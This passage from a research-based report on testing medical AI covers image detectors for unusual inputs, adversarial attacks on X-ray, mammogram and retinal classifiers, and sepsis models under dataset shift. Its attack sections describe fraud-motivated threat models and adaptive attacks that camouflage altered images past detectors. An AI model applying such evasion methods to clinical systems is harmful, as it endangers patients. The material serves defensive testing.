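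All of these AUROC values are also optimistic. For each kind of object, the researchers reported the setting that worked best on it, which a hospital could not know in advance. The choice of setting matters a great deal, because at some layers of the model the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black.

The failures matter clinically because the diagnostic model's accuracy dropped by about 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink. These are also by far the most common ink colours in the collection, with 1,481 purple and 839 black photographs. A developer who tested only on red ink would overestimate how well the detector protects patients.

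Anthony and colleagues tried two remedies. Randomly varying the colours of training images helped some detectors and harmed others, and strong variation lowered the diagnostic model's accuracy on clean photographs by 5.5 points. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour worked better. They identified these directions using colour charts and tested the correction on ink, where the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.758 on dissimilar colours and did not fall on red. Removing ten directions made the detector much worse on both dissimilar colours and red, and one other detector got worse even with five removed. The remedy needs sample images of coloured objects, so it may not help with a change for which nobody thought to collect images.

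### A benchmark from new scanners to the wrong organ

Images can differ from the training data in many ways besides colour. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 medical datasets to cover three tasks: recognising dividing cells in tumour tissue, identifying instruments in gallbladder surgery, and telling Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI scans. For each task, it sorts the unusual images by how far they depart from the training data.

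The mildest changes, such as a different slide scanner, smoke in the surgical video or another type of MRI scan, alter the picture but not the task. The middle range, labelled *near-OOD* in the benchmark, consists of other types of tumour (some from dogs), instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or large tumours. The most distant images come from another medical field or body part, such as images of cervical cells, cataract surgery or MRI scans of the heart.

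The team ranked 24 detectors by their average AUROC on the middle range, where they considered a missed image most dangerous. All 24 work on a finished model without retraining it. The table shows five of them.

| Rank | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mahalanobis distance, weighted over many layers | 0.961 | 12.0% |
| 2 | ViM, which combines features with class outputs | 0.807 | 48.8% |
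| 4 | Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 0.786 | 51.3% |
| 5 | Nearest neighbour | 0.716 | 62.6% |
| 17 | Highest class probability | 0.532 | 91.7% |

In the clinic with 10 unusual images, a detector that uses the highest class probability would miss about 9 of them. A model can be more confident on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones, as Gutbrod and colleagues found with their surgical model. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled an ordinary frame as a grasper, but 94% when it gave that label to instruments from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which it had not been trained on.

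Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the winning detector's lead is partly an artefact. The detector draws on early layers of the model, which respond to colours and edges, so it is very good at detecting images from a new scanner. It separated one group of tumours almost perfectly when the species, hospital and scanner all differed from the training data. It did far worse on another tumour type from the same hospital and scanner as the training data. At a hospital that always uses the same scanner, the detector could therefore be much worse at flagging a new disease than its average score suggests.

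Images further from the training data were not reliably easier to detect either. On the surgical task, the single-layer Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.765 for instruments from other operations but only 0.515 for images of bowel polyps and cataract surgery. The nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.378 on those distant images, so it usually rated them as more ordinary than real gallbladder surgery. Detectors therefore need testing even on images of the wrong organ, and rejecting those images does not show that a detector will reject subtler changes.

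Detectors also ranked differently on medical images than on everyday photographs. Detectors based on class probabilities tend to do well on photographs, but those based on features did better on the medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that this is because medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may make the clusters of features more compact, but they leave the question open.

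### Holding out whole diseases

OpenMIBOOD tuned every detector's settings on one part of each near-OOD dataset and tested the detectors on another part. This gave them some help, because the test images were new but showed the same kinds of change as the tuning images. The winning detector also used examples of unusual images to set the weights of its layers.

Google researchers had already used a stricter design for skin disease. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, started from 14,427 cases that medical assistants had photographed with ordinary digital cameras at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. The model had to tell apart the 26 conditions that had at least 100 cases each. The other 199 conditions were too rare for that, and some had only a single case.

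The team assigned 68 of the rare conditions to training, 66 to choosing settings and 65 to the final test. No rare condition or patient appeared in more than one group. The groups had a similar mix of skin types and of conditions that are dangerous if untreated. In the final test, a detector had to separate 937 cases of the 65 unseen conditions from 1,192 cases of the common ones.

Detection was difficult, with an AUROC of 0.721 for the highest class probability and 0.681 for the Mahalanobis distance. In OpenMIBOOD, the Mahalanobis distance was the better of the two. Guha Roy and colleagues attribute its lower score here to a shortage of data. They explain that with 512 features, the method has to estimate 512 averages and a 512 × 512 covariance matrix, and some of the common conditions had too few cases for that.

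Their own method gives the model a separate output for each of the 68 rare training conditions. At test time, the system adds up the probabilities of these outputs, and a high total marks the case as unusual. The model cannot identify an unseen condition, but it can learn what rare conditions tend to have in common. AUROC rose to 0.794, and to 0.830 when the team combined five models. It increased with the number of rare conditions in the training data, from 0.731 with 17 to 0.794 with all 68, and had not levelled off.

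Training on known rare diseases does not invalidate the test, because the 65 test conditions are kept out of both training and tuning. Guha Roy and colleagues note that the design may even be too strict, since clinics will also see some rare conditions that were in the training data. It is better to err on the strict side when testing a claim about unseen disease.

### Rejecting a scan during eye surgery

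A skin clinic can set a withheld photograph aside for a dermatologist, but a surgical robot with a needle near the retina cannot pause for such a review. In *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery*, Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues (2023) studied a needle with a built-in optical probe that takes about 700 depth readings per second. A model estimates the distance to the retina from these readings, and a wrong estimate could injure the eye.

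The detector takes ten consecutive readings at a time, covering about 14 milliseconds. It computes a Mahalanobis distance at each of nine layers of a network, adds them, and rejects all ten readings if the total exceeds the threshold. The team fitted the detector to just 334 clean samples from three pig eyes and tested it on a fourth eye.

For comparison, the researchers trained another detector on readings damaged by four artificial faults, such as added noise. It matched the Mahalanobis detector in a test that included those faults. It did worse on four faults that were not in its training data, most clearly when the researchers zoomed the signal or pasted in a bright rectangle. It also did much worse on 258 naturally damaged samples from the pig recordings. If the researchers had tested only on familiar faults, they could have chosen the weaker detector.

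In the test of distance errors, rejecting bad readings with the Mahalanobis detector kept the average error almost constant even when 90% of the samples were damaged. But the researchers set the threshold using the share of damaged samples, which no operating room would know. If 30% were damaged, the system rejected the 30% with the worst scores. Jungo and colleagues describe the delay as minimal but don't report a time. On the skin photographs, Anthony and colleagues measured about 12 milliseconds per image for a Mahalanobis detector and almost 4.8 seconds for one that uses reconstruction error. The hardware and images differ, but at 700 readings per second, the probe would take more than 3,300 readings while the slower method scored one image.

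Even when the detector rejects a signal quickly, the robot is left without a distance estimate. Safety then depends on whether the needle stops or withdraws and how quickly the surgeon notices, and a test on recorded signals cannot measure either.

### Unusual images and wrong answers

Wrong answers harm patients, and a model can be right on an unusual image and wrong on an ordinary one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a detector by the errors it stops. In their example, a model correctly classified 93.7% of small photographs of animals and vehicles, 80.4% after moderate brightening and 37.9% after extreme brightening.

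A detector that rejected every moderately brightened photograph and accepted every original would get a perfect AUROC for telling them apart. It would also discard about four correct answers for each wrong one it stopped, and let through every error the model made on the originals. Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors on 54 combinations of model and unusual data. They found that excellent results at spotting unusual images can give a false impression of safety and do not show which detector is best at catching errors.

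In the clinic with 10,000 images, if the model misreads 5% of ordinary images, a perfect OOD detector removes the 10 unusual ones and leaves about 500 wrong answers. Later work on software that monitors such models has taken up this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges a detector by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the image came from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with cameras that guide aircraft landings, treats unusualness as at best a rough stand-in for error.

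The objection is weaker when the disease itself is new. A model with 26 possible answers cannot be right about a 27th condition, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge, so every such image the detector lets through produces an error. The objection is strongest for changes of lighting, camera or background, where the model may still classify the image correctly.

Anthony and colleagues reply that a correct answer may be luck. If ink covers the part of the lesion that a diagnosis depends on, the model can still be right by chance, but nobody should rely on its answer. A related reply concerns the *intended use*, meaning the purpose, patients, users and setting for which the manufacturer sells the device. For example, Lunit INSIGHT made a correct finding in a 17-month-old boy, although its maker intended the program for adults only. Withholding that result would be a mistake by Guérin and colleagues'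 standard but correct by the standard of intended use.

This reply is a better argument for input checks than for OOD scores. Reading a patient's age or the camera model from the image file is simpler and more reliable than inferring them from features. A score based on features is most useful for what the file does not record, such as ink, a rare disease or a damaged signal. In some of these cases, the score is also the only thing a tester can measure. Jungo and colleagues could not count distance errors on the naturally damaged readings, because nobody could mark the retina's true position.

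When the correct diagnosis for an image is known, testers should record whether the image falls within the intended use and whether the model's answer is right. The share of images outside the intended use that the detector lets through shows how well it enforces the manufacturer's limits. The number of wrong answers it lets through, across all images, shows how much harm remains possible.

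## X-ray and mammogram classifiers tested against new attacks

An attacker can keep trying altered images until one gets past the detector, whereas the pen marks, rare diseases and new scanners in the previous section were not designed to evade it. Tests on altered X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs therefore need a different design from tests on unusual ones. Some published results look reassuring only because the test attacks were designed without taking the defence into account.

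### Who would alter a medical image

Researchers most often propose money as the motive for an attack. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. A dermatologist in Florida had recently received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to require software to confirm some diagnoses before paying for treatment, which would give a dishonest doctor a reason to alter the image.

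The table gives threat models for four of Finlayson and colleagues' hypothetical attackers and for an intruder in a hospital's network. Their paper does not specify what each attacker knows, so the third column lists plausible assumptions that a tester could start from.

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist billing for surgery | A harmless lesion classified as malignant | The model's general design, if published | Own photographs, before they go to the insurer |
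| Company testing a cancer drug | Tumours measured as smaller | The software that the regulator requires | Trial scans, before the analysis |
| Insurer avoiding the cost of eye surgery | Mild disease classified as absent | Possibly the full model | Photographs that arrive with claims |
| Eye doctor seeking more positive results | Every eye classified as diseased | The model's general design | The camera lens, but no files |
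| Intruder in a hospital network | Disease hidden or invented | Anything from nothing to a stolen copy of the model | Images on their way to the software |

The first four attackers would not have to break into a computer, because they handle the images or the camera as part of their work. The intruder could plausibly gain access too, as Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks. However, ransomware gangs make money by locking files and gain little from changing a diagnosis unnoticed.

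No independently confirmed attack of this kind on a clinical model appears to have been reported by October 2026. In a March 2026 Straits Times report, *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, the lead researcher still describes hackers planting false images in a hospital as a possibility. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* claims that someone altered 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an English hospital trust over about six weeks, but it names neither the trust nor a source, and no regulator or news organisation seems to have confirmed it. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because a successful one would look like an ordinary AI mistake, but without confirmed cases nobody can say how common attacks are.

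### The worst error within a limit

Most tests limit how much an attack may change an image. A common limit, written *ε*, is the furthest that any single pixel value may move. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, an *ε* of 1/255 allows each value to move by one level, which a person cannot see. If *h* is the model, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its correct diagnosis and *δ* the change, then

$$\text{worst-case error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[h(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big]$$

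Worst-case error counts an image as an error if any permitted change makes the model misclassify it. Error under random noise instead averages over random changes. An image that the model misclassifies for only one change in a billion therefore adds a full error to the worst-case measure but almost nothing to the random-noise measure.

Random and adversarial changes of the same size can have very different effects because images have so many pixels. A simple model might add up 150,528 numbers, as many as a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains, giving each a weight of +1 or −1. Random changes of +*ε* or −*ε* to these numbers mostly cancel, so the total typically moves by about √150,528 × *ε*, or 388*ε*. If every change pushes the total in the same direction, it moves by 150,528*ε*, 388 times as far. Clinical models are more complicated, but Finlayson and colleagues report that researchers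 generally trace adversarial inputs to parts of the model that add up numbers in much this way.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how small a change to an image can make a classifier fail. Their model recognised collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with 94.0% accuracy. When attacks could change each pixel by at most one brightness level, the simplest reduced accuracy to 1.9% and three stronger ones reduced it to zero. Models for everyday photographs often withstand changes of up to eight levels. *No Evidence of Disease*, a paper on newer software that drafts chest CT reports, describes the large models behind such software as highly susceptible to attack.

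The three stronger attacks also brought accuracy below 2% with changes of only 0.3 of a brightness level. A file that stores whole levels would round such a change away. A tester should therefore save each altered image in the format the device receives and reopen it before counting the result.

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so testers run attacks that search for a harmful one. The worst-case error is at least as high as the error they find. If an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed a harmful change.

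Finlayson and colleagues used a control to separate the effect of a deliberate attack from that of merely disrupting the image. Their model classified unaltered retinal photographs with 91.0% accuracy. Adding a visible patch taken from an ordinary retinal image reduced accuracy to 78.5%, while adding a patch designed to deceive the model reduced it to 0.3%. The model's average confidence rose from 90% on the unaltered photographs to 99% on those with the deceptive patch, so withholding low-confidence answers would not have helped.

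The same control on chest X-rays is harder to interpret. Accuracy with the ordinary patch was 92.1%, close to the 94.9% on unaltered X-rays, but AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, which is near chance. Accuracy probably stayed high because most of the X-rays showed no collapsed lung, so a model that almost never predicts one is usually right. Testers should report errors on diseased and healthy patients separately.

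### Perfect detection until the attacker adapted

Ma and colleagues also tried to detect the altered images by training simple detectors on the diagnostic model's features. One kind of detector reached an AUROC above 0.98 against all four attacks on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and close-up images of skin. When the team trained a detector on one attack and tested it on the other three, its AUROC was 1.000 on each. They attribute these results to the attacks drawing the model's attention away from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the picture, which left the features far from those of ordinary images.

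Those three attacks were new to the detector but closely resembled the one it was trained on. All four used the model's own calculations to adjust individual pixels, kept the changes within the same kind of limit, and were designed only to change the diagnosis, without also avoiding detection. Ma and colleagues suggested that later attacks might produce features indistinguishable from normal ones.

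Yao, He and colleagues tested that possibility in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They first proved that the usual attacks on a model with two possible diagnoses keep pushing the features in one fixed direction, so the features end up far from normal. They then designed an adaptive attack that was also meant to keep the features typical of real images at every layer of the model. The table shows the results on chest X-rays altered by about one brightness level. The last two columns give the share of altered X-rays that each detector caught at a threshold that also rejected 10% of unaltered ones.

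| Detector | AUROC, usual attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Caught, usual attack | Caught, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 | 0.000 | 100% | 0% |
| Kernel density (how crowded the features' neighbourhood is) | 1.000 | 0.731 | 100% | 6.8% |
| Local dimensionality (how distances to neighbours grow) | 1.000 | 0.486 | 100% | 1.8% |
| Neural network trained on altered images | 1.000 | 0.318 | 100% | 0.7% |

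An AUROC of zero means the Mahalanobis detector rated every altered X-ray as more ordinary than every real one. A manufacturer could reject images that look too typical, but an attacker who learned of this could aim for an average Mahalanobis distance instead. At the chosen threshold, the kernel-density detector rejected a smaller share of altered X-rays than of real ones, although its AUROC of 0.731 suggests some protection.

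The result of an adaptive test also depends on how good the attack is. Yao and colleagues compared their new attack with an older adaptive attack that targeted only the kernel-density detector. The older attack reduced that detector's AUROC to 0.582 but left the neural-network detector at 0.956. In the same comparison, the new attack reduced the neural-network detector's AUROC to 0.326, so a tester who used only the older attack would have approved a detector that the new one defeats. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), concludes that defences are deficient if they rely only on OOD scores to detect attacks.

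Finlayson and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that quickly broke a series of promising defences. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found that the field still lacked a unified and fair way to measure defences.

A comparison of two diagnostic models under attack can be skewed if the attack was designed for a model similar to one of them. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues on retinal photographs. Altered photographs reduced the accuracy of an ordinary deep-learning model by 45%, but reduced that of a model that looks for individual signs of disease, as IDx-DR does, by only 0.6%. However, the researchers had altered the photographs to deceive a third model, which was also an ordinary deep-learning model. The second model may be more robust, or it may only have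 differed more from the one the attack was designed for.

### What radiologists recognise

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested whether altered mammograms would fool a diagnostic model and whether radiologists would notice the changes. Using mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, they trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and remove it from those of women with cancer. They then altered the 363 test images that their diagnostic model had classified correctly, and the model changed its answer on 251 of them (69.1%). After the generators removed cancerous tissue from 44 images, the model reported no cancer in 42. After they added it to the other 319, the model reported cancer in 209.

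Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms was real. Half were fake, and each specialist recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The one who recognised 71% also labelled 6% of the real mammograms as fake. If a clinic took 10,000 mammograms and one was fake, a radiologist with those rates would have a 71% chance of catching the fake and would also label about 600 real mammograms as fake.

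Training clearly helped only one radiologist. After studying 100 real mammograms beside their altered versions, she recognised 51% of fakes, up from 35%, and almost as many real images as before. A second radiologist improved from 51% to 65% on fakes but dropped from 65% to 49% on real images, so she had mostly become more inclined to call any image fake. The least experienced radiologist got worse at spotting fakes, dropping from 44% to 27%.

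The Radiology study reported by The Straits Times gave 17 radiologists a mix of real X-rays and ones generated entirely by AI. When they weren't told to expect fakes, as in ordinary work, only 41% noticed the generated images. Once they knew, they sorted real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, when guessing would give 50%. Years of experience made no difference, according to SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can’t Tell These AI X-Rays Are Fake*.

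How much a radiologist can help depends on what the attacker changed. If the change is too small to see, the tumour is still visible, and a radiologist who reads the image independently can overrule the software. This protection is incomplete, because radiologists in the lung-cancer experiment described earlier missed far more cancers when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. If the attacker has removed the tumour from the image, there is no visible tumour for either the radiologist or the software to find. The model in Zhou and colleagues' study often classified altered images according to what they showed, so making it more robust would not have protected the patient.

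A hospital can stop such changes only by checking the file or comparing it with other evidence, such as earlier scans. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the imaging device store a *hash* of each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if any pixel changes. The diagnostic software can recompute the code and withhold its output if the codes differ. This works even against alteration methods that nobody has invented yet, provided that the attacker cannot replace the stored code. A tester can change one pixel between the archive and the software and see whether a result still appears. The tester should also send normally compressed and resized images, because harmless processing changes the code too and could make the software withhold results needlessly. A hash does not help if the eye doctor in the table has put a deceptive patch on the lens, since the camera then records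 the altered picture as the original.

### Chest X-rays redrawn by an image generator

Limits on pixel changes exclude many alterations that a radiologist would accept as normal. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that redraws the whole X-ray. It uses a *diffusion model*, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. The attack steers the model towards a version that looks like the original but receives a different diagnosis from the classifier.

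The researchers tested three common classifier designs on two tasks: detecting atelectasis (partial lung collapse) and recognising 15 chest diseases at once. They compared the diffusion attack with three pixel attacks. The table gives AUROC, with the most damaging pixel attack in the middle column.

| Task and classifier | Unaltered | Strongest pixel attack | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
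| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| 15 diseases, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.488 |
| 15 diseases, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| 15 diseases, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.496 | 0.444 |

The paper doesn't report the share of X-rays on which the attack succeeded. On the atelectasis task, an attack that reversed every answer would produce an AUROC of zero, so values between 0.389 and 0.565 mean that the tested attack failed on many X-rays.

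A clinician found the same diagnosis before and after the change in 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the images from the other task. In the remaining 26.2%, the attack may have altered the visible signs of disease, so a different answer from the software is not clearly a mistake. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a single clinician. They did not ask the clinician whether the images looked altered. By three standard measures, the redrawn X-rays were more similar to the originals than those from the pixel attacks, which makes them harder to notice by eye. The researchers did not test whether a detector could catch them.

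Pal and colleagues conclude that tests based only on pixel changes may underestimate the risk. Their comparison only weakly supports this, because their pixel attacks did unusually little damage. Projected gradient descent, for example, only reduced the ResNet's AUROC on atelectasis from 0.756 to 0.745. When Finlayson and colleagues used the same method with full knowledge of a ResNet that detected collapsed lungs, its AUROC fell to zero. Stronger pixel attacks might have done more damage than the diffusion attack.

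Other recent work suggests that requiring altered images to stay realistic can restrict an attacker. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, made attacks keep an image's radiomic statistics, which are numerical measurements of features such as texture, nearly the same. Under a strict limit, the attacks consistently failed to change the models' answers meaningfully. The two results are compatible because an image can look right to a clinician and still have unusual statistics. A detector based on such statistics might therefore catch redrawn X-rays, but it would need to be tested against attacks designed to evade it.

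The better argument for including redrawn images is that they fall outside the usual limit on how much each pixel may change. A model can have a low worst-case error when each pixel changes by at most one brightness level, and still fail when a generator slightly changes the texture of the whole lung.

### Training on attacks and what it costs

*Adversarial training* teaches a model to answer correctly on altered images. In its standard form, it adjusts the model's internal numbers *θ* to reduce the largest loss *ℓ* that a permitted change can cause, where the loss is a measure of how wrong an answer is:

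$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The search for harmful changes starts again on each improved version of the model. Pal and colleagues used a simpler method, adding altered X-rays with the correct labels to the training data and retraining the classifier.

Training with the larger of two amounts of altered X-rays raised the EfficientNet's AUROC for 15 diseases from 0.444 to 0.536 under the diffusion attack, and from about 0.51 to between 0.58 and 0.60 under the three pixel attacks. The original classifier scored 0.799 on unaltered X-rays, so the training recovered 26% of the AUROC lost to the diffusion attack and between 21% and 34% of that lost to the pixel attacks. Blurring or compressing the X-rays before classification helped even less, with an AUROC below 0.47 under the diffusion attack.

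It is unclear how far this protection extended to attacks outside the training data. The methods section suggests that the added X-rays came from the diffusion attack, in which case the improvement against pixel attacks is evidence that it did extend. But Pal and colleagues also describe their aim as testing whether defences developed for pixel attacks work against diffusion, which suggests that the added X-rays came from pixel attacks. If the training data included all four attacks, the improvement is not evidence of protection against unseen ones. Whichever attacks were included, the retrained classifier did only a little better than chance under attack. Pal and colleagues do not say whether they generated new attacks against the retrained classifier. If they reused the old images, an adaptive attacker could probably do more damage.

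They also don't report how accurate the retrained classifier was on unaltered X-rays. Finlayson and colleagues cite several papers in which greater robustness came with lower ordinary accuracy, and they regard this as an ethical dilemma. As an invented example, suppose a hospital takes 100,000 X-rays a year and adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by two percentage points, which adds about 2,000 errors. If the training also reduces an attack's success rate from 90% to 40%, it prevents 50 errors for every 100 altered X-rays. About 4,000 X-rays a year would have to be altered before the training prevented as many errors as it added. An attacker may pick cases where an error does the most harm, but with no confirmed attacks, a hospital could easily lose more from the defence than it gains. Checking the file's hash doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

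### Leaving out a whole family of attacks

Ma and colleagues' detector scored perfectly on three attacks it had not met because they all belonged to the same family as the one it had. A stricter test groups attacks by what they change in the image and leaves out one whole group at a time. For chest X-rays, the groups might be small pixel changes, visible patches and redrawn images. The procedure resembles the skin-disease study that kept whole conditions out of training:

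1. Define the families before building the defence.
2. Build and tune the defence on all families except one, including any choice of threshold.
3. Freeze the system and test it on the family left out.
4. Repeat with a fresh build for each of the other families.

All images derived from the same patient have to stay together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the defence might recognise the patient's X-ray rather than the alteration.

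The invented results below show the share of altered X-rays that cause a silent failure. The last column gives the results of repeating the test with an adaptive attack.

| Family | Used to build the defence | Left out | Left out, with an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | 4% | 9% | 62% |
| Visible patches | 3% | 41% | 70% |
| Redrawn images | 12% | 48% | 66% |

The second column of results shows that the defence depends heavily on earlier exposure to the type of attack, except for small pixel changes. Reporting only the first column would therefore make the defence look better than it is. The average attack success rate in the second column is 33%, but this is misleading because an attacker can choose redrawn images, which succeed 48% of the time. The last column shows how much protection remains once someone has studied the defence.

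Three attack families are a small sample for this test, and the next one invented may differ more from all three than they differ from each other. The finished product would normally learn from every known family, so the versions tested are slightly weaker. Testers also have to decide what counts as a separate family. A manufacturer could make a defence look good by splitting one family into several and leaving out one part at a time, as happened unintentionally with Ma and colleagues' four attacks.

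### Whether full-knowledge attacks exaggerate the risk

Many of the most alarming results assume that the attacker has a complete copy of the model, including its weights. A dermatologist who wants to deceive an insurer is unlikely to have one, and the software's maker may also keep its design and training data secret. Critics can reasonably argue that an accuracy of 0% against an attacker with full access exaggerates how badly the model would fail in a clinic.

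Attacks often work even when the attacker knows less about the target model. Finlayson and colleagues altered images using a substitute model they had trained themselves, then tried them on the target. Accuracy fell to 15.1% on chest X-rays, 37.9% on skin images and 0.01% on retinal photographs. Yao and colleagues repeated their adaptive attack on retinal photographs knowing only the model's design, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC still dropped from 1.000 to 0.091. But this test allowed pixel changes four times as large as before, and avoiding the detectors reduced the share of wrong diagnoses from 83.2% to 68.2%.

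These replies only partly answer the objection. In both studies, the attacker knew the target's design, but a commercial product might use an unusual design and process each image in ways that weaken the attack. Finlayson and colleagues counter that most successful medical models have used one of a few standard designs. Pal and colleagues have not tested whether their diffusion attack works on a model the attacker cannot inspect.

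A full-knowledge test is still useful because its result does not depend on the defence's design staying secret. Testers should run it alongside attacks limited to the knowledge and access the threat model describes, and report the two separately. If the defence works only against attackers who do not know its design, the manufacturer has to keep that design secret for as long as hospitals use the device, which could be a long time. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most US hospitals still used disease codes published in 1978.

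## Sepsis and deterioration models facing unfamiliar patients and records

Users of a model that reads hospital records can rarely see that an input is unusual, whereas a nurse can see that a retinal photograph is too dark and a radiologist can see that an X-ray shows an infant. These models take in vital signs, laboratory results and prescriptions as numbers and return a patient's risk of death, sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection) or other deterioration. If a result is missing, late or in a new unit of measurement, the model usually receives a different number in its place, and the risk score on the screen looks like any other.

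### How a gap in the record becomes a normal value

*Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez, 2024) notes that some databases store a missing result as a negative number such as −9. A simple limit on each value rejects a heart rate of −9, but not a plausible number that software has filled in for a missing result. One common method repeats the patient's last measurement or, if there is none, inserts a normal one, so an untested patient looks healthy.

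Missing tests can be a sign of severe illness. Sáez and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 patients who went to intensive care so quickly that they had no admission test results. Filling those gaps with normal values makes some of the sickest patients look well.

| Fault | What the model receives | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test, and the database stores −9 | −9 | Limits on each value |
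| Nobody ran the test, and software fills the gap | A normal or earlier value | A count of filled-in values, and the age of each measurement |
| The result arrives two hours late | The previous result | The time at which each result reached the record |
| The laboratory switches lactate from mmol/L to mg/dL | 18 instead of 2 | A comparison of this month's values with last month's |

Lactate builds up in the blood during shock. A reading of 18 in the old unit would mean the patient is close to death, but real patients do reach such values, so a limit wide enough to accept them would also let the unit error through.

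Some models also receive a marker for each filled-in value and can learn how missing measurements usually relate to a patient's risk. That relationship depends on which patients each hospital tests. If one hospital measures lactate only in very ill patients and another measures it in everyone, a model trained at the first may overestimate the risk of every patient at the second.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine

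Epic Systems sells electronic record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The data ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), so COVID-19 did not affect the results.

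The model's AUROC was 0.63, according to the paper's key points. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A later paper from Texas, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cites a sensitivity of 33% for admitted patients at standard thresholds and a positive predictive value of 12% (the share of alerts that are correct).

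These figures imply that the model flagged about 7,000 stays, nearly one in five, and that between 800 and 900 of those involved sepsis. It raised no alert for more than 1,700 other stays with sepsis. These failures were silent, because a missed patient looks the same on the screen as one who is well.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich wrote. The company had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites of its own. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepts that Epic's analysis is not wrong, but objects that it defines sepsis by billing codes. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis during the stay but not when it started, so a score that rises after doctors have begun treatment can pass for a prediction. The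 model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

Results from other hospitals mostly support the Michigan team's findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between hospitals (99.7%) reflected real differences rather than chance, so 0.65 is a poor guide to how well the model would perform at any one hospital.

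### Alerts switched off during the pandemic

In April 2020, Michigan Medicine turned off the sepsis alerts. Finlayson and colleagues explained in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, that COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients and the model was raising false alerts. COVID-19 often causes fever and rapid breathing, as sepsis does. Hospitals had also postponed planned operations, which probably left a larger share of seriously ill patients on the wards.

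This was a distribution shift, and checking records one at a time would not have revealed it, because the temperatures and breathing rates were real. Tracking the daily share of patients with an alert is much more likely to reveal such a change.

Turning off the alerts stopped them for every patient, including those with the bacterial infections the model was meant to find. Whether that was safe depended on how well staff recognised sepsis without the alerts. A hospital can decide in advance what alert rate should lead to a suspension, who may order it, and which screening procedure will replace the alerts.

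### What the second version improved

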